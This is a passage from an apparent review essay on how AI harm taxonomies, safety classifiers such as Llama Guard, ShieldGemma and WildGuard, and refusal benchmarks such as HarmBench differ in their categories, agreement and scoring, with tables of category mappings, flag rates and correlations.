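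OpenAI's clinicians judged replies but did not sort conversations into categories. MIRROR-Eval's experts voted on the definitions before the team revised them. The MIT repository draws on the most frameworks, but its experts ranked risks without checking the boundaries between them. Chandra and colleagues' taxonomy is the only one that people with lived experience of chatbot harm both supplied and reviewed. Cisco has tested consistency in detail but has not published its rules. The largest test of coverage was a later team's test of the AIAAIC list by Abercrombie and colleagues. The disempowerment study covers the most conversations, and the relational-risk study counts behaviour and harm separately. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group for the delusional-spiral inventory.

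Every entry in the last column except AIAAIC's recorded incidents depends on what users or their families said about the harm. None comes from a clinical interview or a health record.

### Mapping self-harm across three lists

The figures in the table come from different definitions, so comparing harm rates across taxonomies requires mapping the categories of one onto those of another. Similar names can make this look easier than it is. Llama Guard 3 Vision, Aegis 2.0 and Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy all have a category for self-harm, but they would sort four invented chatbot replies differently:

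| The chatbot encourages the user to | Llama Guard 3 Vision | Aegis 2.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| cut themselves | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm and suicide, or physical aggression |
| starve to lose weight | Suicide and self-harm | Probably suicide and self-harm | Probably self-harm and suicide |
| use an illegal drug | Non-violent crimes | Controlled substances | Substance abuse, or self-harm and suicide |
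| get drunk every night | No clear match | Possibly controlled substances | Substance abuse, or self-harm and suicide |

Encouraging someone to cut themselves has two possible labels in the companion taxonomy because its definition of physical aggression includes harm to oneself. A researcher can't convert this one-to-many match without rereading the text. Llama Guard 3 Vision has no obvious category for heavy drinking, but it is the only one with a clear match for starvation, because its definition mentions disordered eating.

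These differences can distort comparisons. Zhang and colleagues put 772 excerpts in their category of substance abuse and self-harm, but only 304 of these concern self-harm or suicide. A researcher who treated the whole category as equivalent to Llama Guard's "suicide and self-harm" would overstate the number of self-harm and suicide excerpts by a factor of 2.5.

A careful mapping between two taxonomies compares full definitions, including exclusions, and records whether each category matches its counterpart, is broader or narrower, or only partly overlaps with it. The mapping has to be done in both directions, because one taxonomy can cover everything in another and still contain categories the other lacks. Coders should then label a sample of texts with both codebooks, since definitions that look equivalent may work differently in practice.

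Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, show how much relabelling a mapping can require. They combined 32,460 examples from nine datasets, including Aegis 2.0, under 15 categories. Simply converting the old labels introduced errors, so they had three language models relabel everything. The models agreed fully on 20,133 examples, and people settled the other 12,327 (38%). Some of those disagreements were probably about which categories applied rather than whether the text was unsafe, because the models had to agree on both.

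### Whether flaggers built on different lists agree

Two flaggers meant to detect harmful replies in general should mostly flag the same ones. Agreement between different instruments meant to measure the same thing is called convergent validity. Flaggers can disagree because their lists of harms differ, because they have different thresholds, or because one of them misinterprets the text.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three flaggers in RAG-Safety-Bench, a test of chatbots that look up documents before answering. Five chatbots answered 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with related documents that didn't contain it, and with unrelated documents. Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard then judged the replies.

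Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed with a kappa of 0.66. The two pairs that included ShieldGemma had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. Together with the models' published flag rates, these figures imply agreement on positives of about 72% for Llama Guard and WildGuard and about 56% for the other pairs. The study also reports a four-way kappa of 0.56, but the fourth rater appears to have judged the reply's accuracy rather than its harm.

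Agreement on the overall flag rate conceals large differences between subjects:

| Share of replies flagged | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma's near-zero rate for fraud is probably due to its list of harm categories. It checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, none of which clearly covers scams. The gap on chemical weapons is harder to explain this way, because Llama Guard has a category for them. Llama Guard may have a higher threshold, or one of the flaggers may be making mistakes. The study has no human harm labels for these replies that could show which explanation is right.

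Two flaggers can disagree largely because they set different thresholds for harm. *MUSE* (2026) compares WildGuard with a language model acting as judge on 290 replies from longer conversations in which someone tried to elicit harmful content. When the judge counted only full compliance as harmful, the two agreed on 62.1% of replies, with a kappa of 0.28. When it also counted partial compliance, agreement rose to 78% and kappa to 0.53.

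A flagger's performance also depends on its underlying model. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 flaggers against a single list of nine risk categories, using reference labels that came mostly from language models. F1 for prompts ranged from 40% to 91%. Two sizes of Llama Guard 3 scored 48% and 73%, and small differences between their category lists are unlikely to explain such a gap. A flagger's low score therefore doesn't show that its taxonomy is bad.

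Mo and colleagues' results suggest that shared definitions can remove much of the difference. Before extra training, nine flaggers correctly separated safe from unsafe text in 45% to 77% of cases. After eight of them had trained on the same labels, the range was 87% to 89%, and even a small model came close to the best. But the flaggers learned the style of the datasets as well as the definitions. When Mo and colleagues tested four of the trained flaggers on two datasets left out of training, their average F1 across categories was only 19% to 29%.

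### Separating prompts, scorers and categories

Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied where disagreements between benchmarks come from. They separated each of their five benchmarks, all based on AI companies' usage policies, into its prompts and its scorer. They then gave every set of prompts to 13 open models and ran every scorer on the replies, which made 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

A model's unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed fixed, compared with 9.9 points when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed fixed. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, a result Khan and Hadfield-Menell reasonably call suggestive. Their study can't show which part of a scorer matters most, because each scorer combines a particular language model with its own instructions, examples, scale and threshold.

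Strictness seems to make a scorer more stable. JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, varied least across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 5.6 points. HarmEval's, which checks whether a reply raises an ethical concern, varied by 13.9 points. HarmEval's prompts also produced the most disagreement between scorers. HarmEval selected its prompts for toxic wording, which often leads to replies that explain a sensitive subject without clearly helping anyone do harm.

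The choice of benchmark had little effect on which models ranked safest or least safe, but a large effect on the order of those in between. One model trained for financial questions moved across nine of the 13 positions, depending on the prompts and scorer. A company choosing between two mid-ranked models could therefore reach a different decision with a different benchmark.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell examined categories with a test that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. If a privacy score measures how a model handles privacy, two benchmarks should rank models similarly on privacy. The two privacy rankings should also match each other more closely than either matches the same benchmark's rankings for unrelated harms. Four of the ten categories passed. The table shows the two strongest and the three weakest.

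| Category | Correlation between benchmarks, same category | Correlation within a benchmark, different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The correlations for privacy and political campaigning are low, so comparing those scores across benchmarks could be misleading. Categories with the same name may contain quite different prompts, and scorers disagree on cases such as a response that refuses but then explains a sensitive topic.

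The evidence for the fraud category is weaker than its pass suggests. A model's fraud ranking on one benchmark correlates only slightly more strongly with its fraud ranking on another than with its rankings for other harms on the same benchmark. Both correlations may mostly reflect a general willingness to comply. With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.95, so a margin of 0.03 could easily be chance. Khan and Hadfield-Menell present the category analysis as exploratory.

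The result also shows that borrowing from a respected framework does not ensure agreement. The five benchmarks in the crossed evaluation all drew on the same kind of source but still differed on what counted as a privacy harm. Grounding is still worthwhile because readers can see where a definition came from and compare it with others more easily. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that only 79 (38%) explicitly grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or societal standard, though they treat their exact counts as indicative.

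The review found other gaps that affect comparisons. Only 34% of the benchmarks listed the risks they left uncovered, and 68% used isolated single-turn exchanges. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels.

### Whether categories can be added into one score

Leaderboards often combine categories into one safety score, which is easiest to interpret if all the categories reflect a single trait, such as a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether this holds for HarmBench, using results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a leaderboard run at Stanford. They chose HarmBench because almost every model passed almost every item on the leaderboard's three other refusal tests.

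They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions at the same time. In its common two-parameter form:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates models with different tendencies. If one θ per model is enough, a model that refuses well on one kind of item should refuse well on the others, after allowing for difficulty.

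Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and compared how well different versions predicted them. One version gave each model three traits, one each for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. This version assigned the hidden results a typical probability of 77%, compared with 72% for the best single-trait version. A version with seven traits, based on HarmBench's subject categories, did about as well as the one with three.

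The copyright items stood out most. Their trait correlated at 0.45 with the trait for direct requests, while the traits for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79. A likely reason is that reproducing a protected text depends partly on whether the model memorised it, which has little to do with refusing dangerous requests. Separate traits still predicted better without the copyright items, but the typical probability rose only from 75% to 76%.

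This matters because two models can have the same total for very different reasons. Of the 398 items in the analysis, 199 are direct requests, 99 are contextual and 100 concern copyright. Suppose two models pass these shares of each:

| | Direct requests | Contextual requests | Copyright | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 20% | 72% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% | 90% | 73% |

Model B looks slightly safer but fails on six times as many direct requests for harmful help. A publisher worried about lawsuits might still prefer it, but a company running a public chatbot probably should not.

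A single overall score can also exaggerate how differently developers' models perform on particular items. After matching OpenAI and Anthropic models on their overall scores, Stewart and colleagues found 13 items on which the two groups still differed. When they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright items, only one remained. This is consistent with the overall score mixing different abilities, but it doesn't rule out real differences between the developers.

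The audit is limited because many of the models are related to each other, two language models scored every reply, and the team counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it the top safety score. Still, there is good evidence that HarmBench's total doesn't measure a single trait in these models. Categories can still be added together if someone can defend the weight given to each. A household budget can add rent and food, though they are different things, because both have a price.

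Frequency alone is a poor choice of weight. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse by how common each kind of request is in real conversations. Their published results for violence and sexual content don't match their formula, but recalculating them from the same inputs, for an older model called Claude 3 Haiku, gives these estimates:

| Category | Requests not refused | Prevalence per 100,000 queries | Unrefused per 100,000 queries |
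|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5,930 | 901 |

In a simple sum, sexual content would make up about 85% of the total and self-harm about 0.1%, so a company could double its self-harm failures without visibly changing its score. Weighting by severity would help, but the company would have to decide how many explicit stories are as bad as one reply that encourages suicide. Publishing the category rates beside any total would let readers who disagree with that decision apply their own weights.
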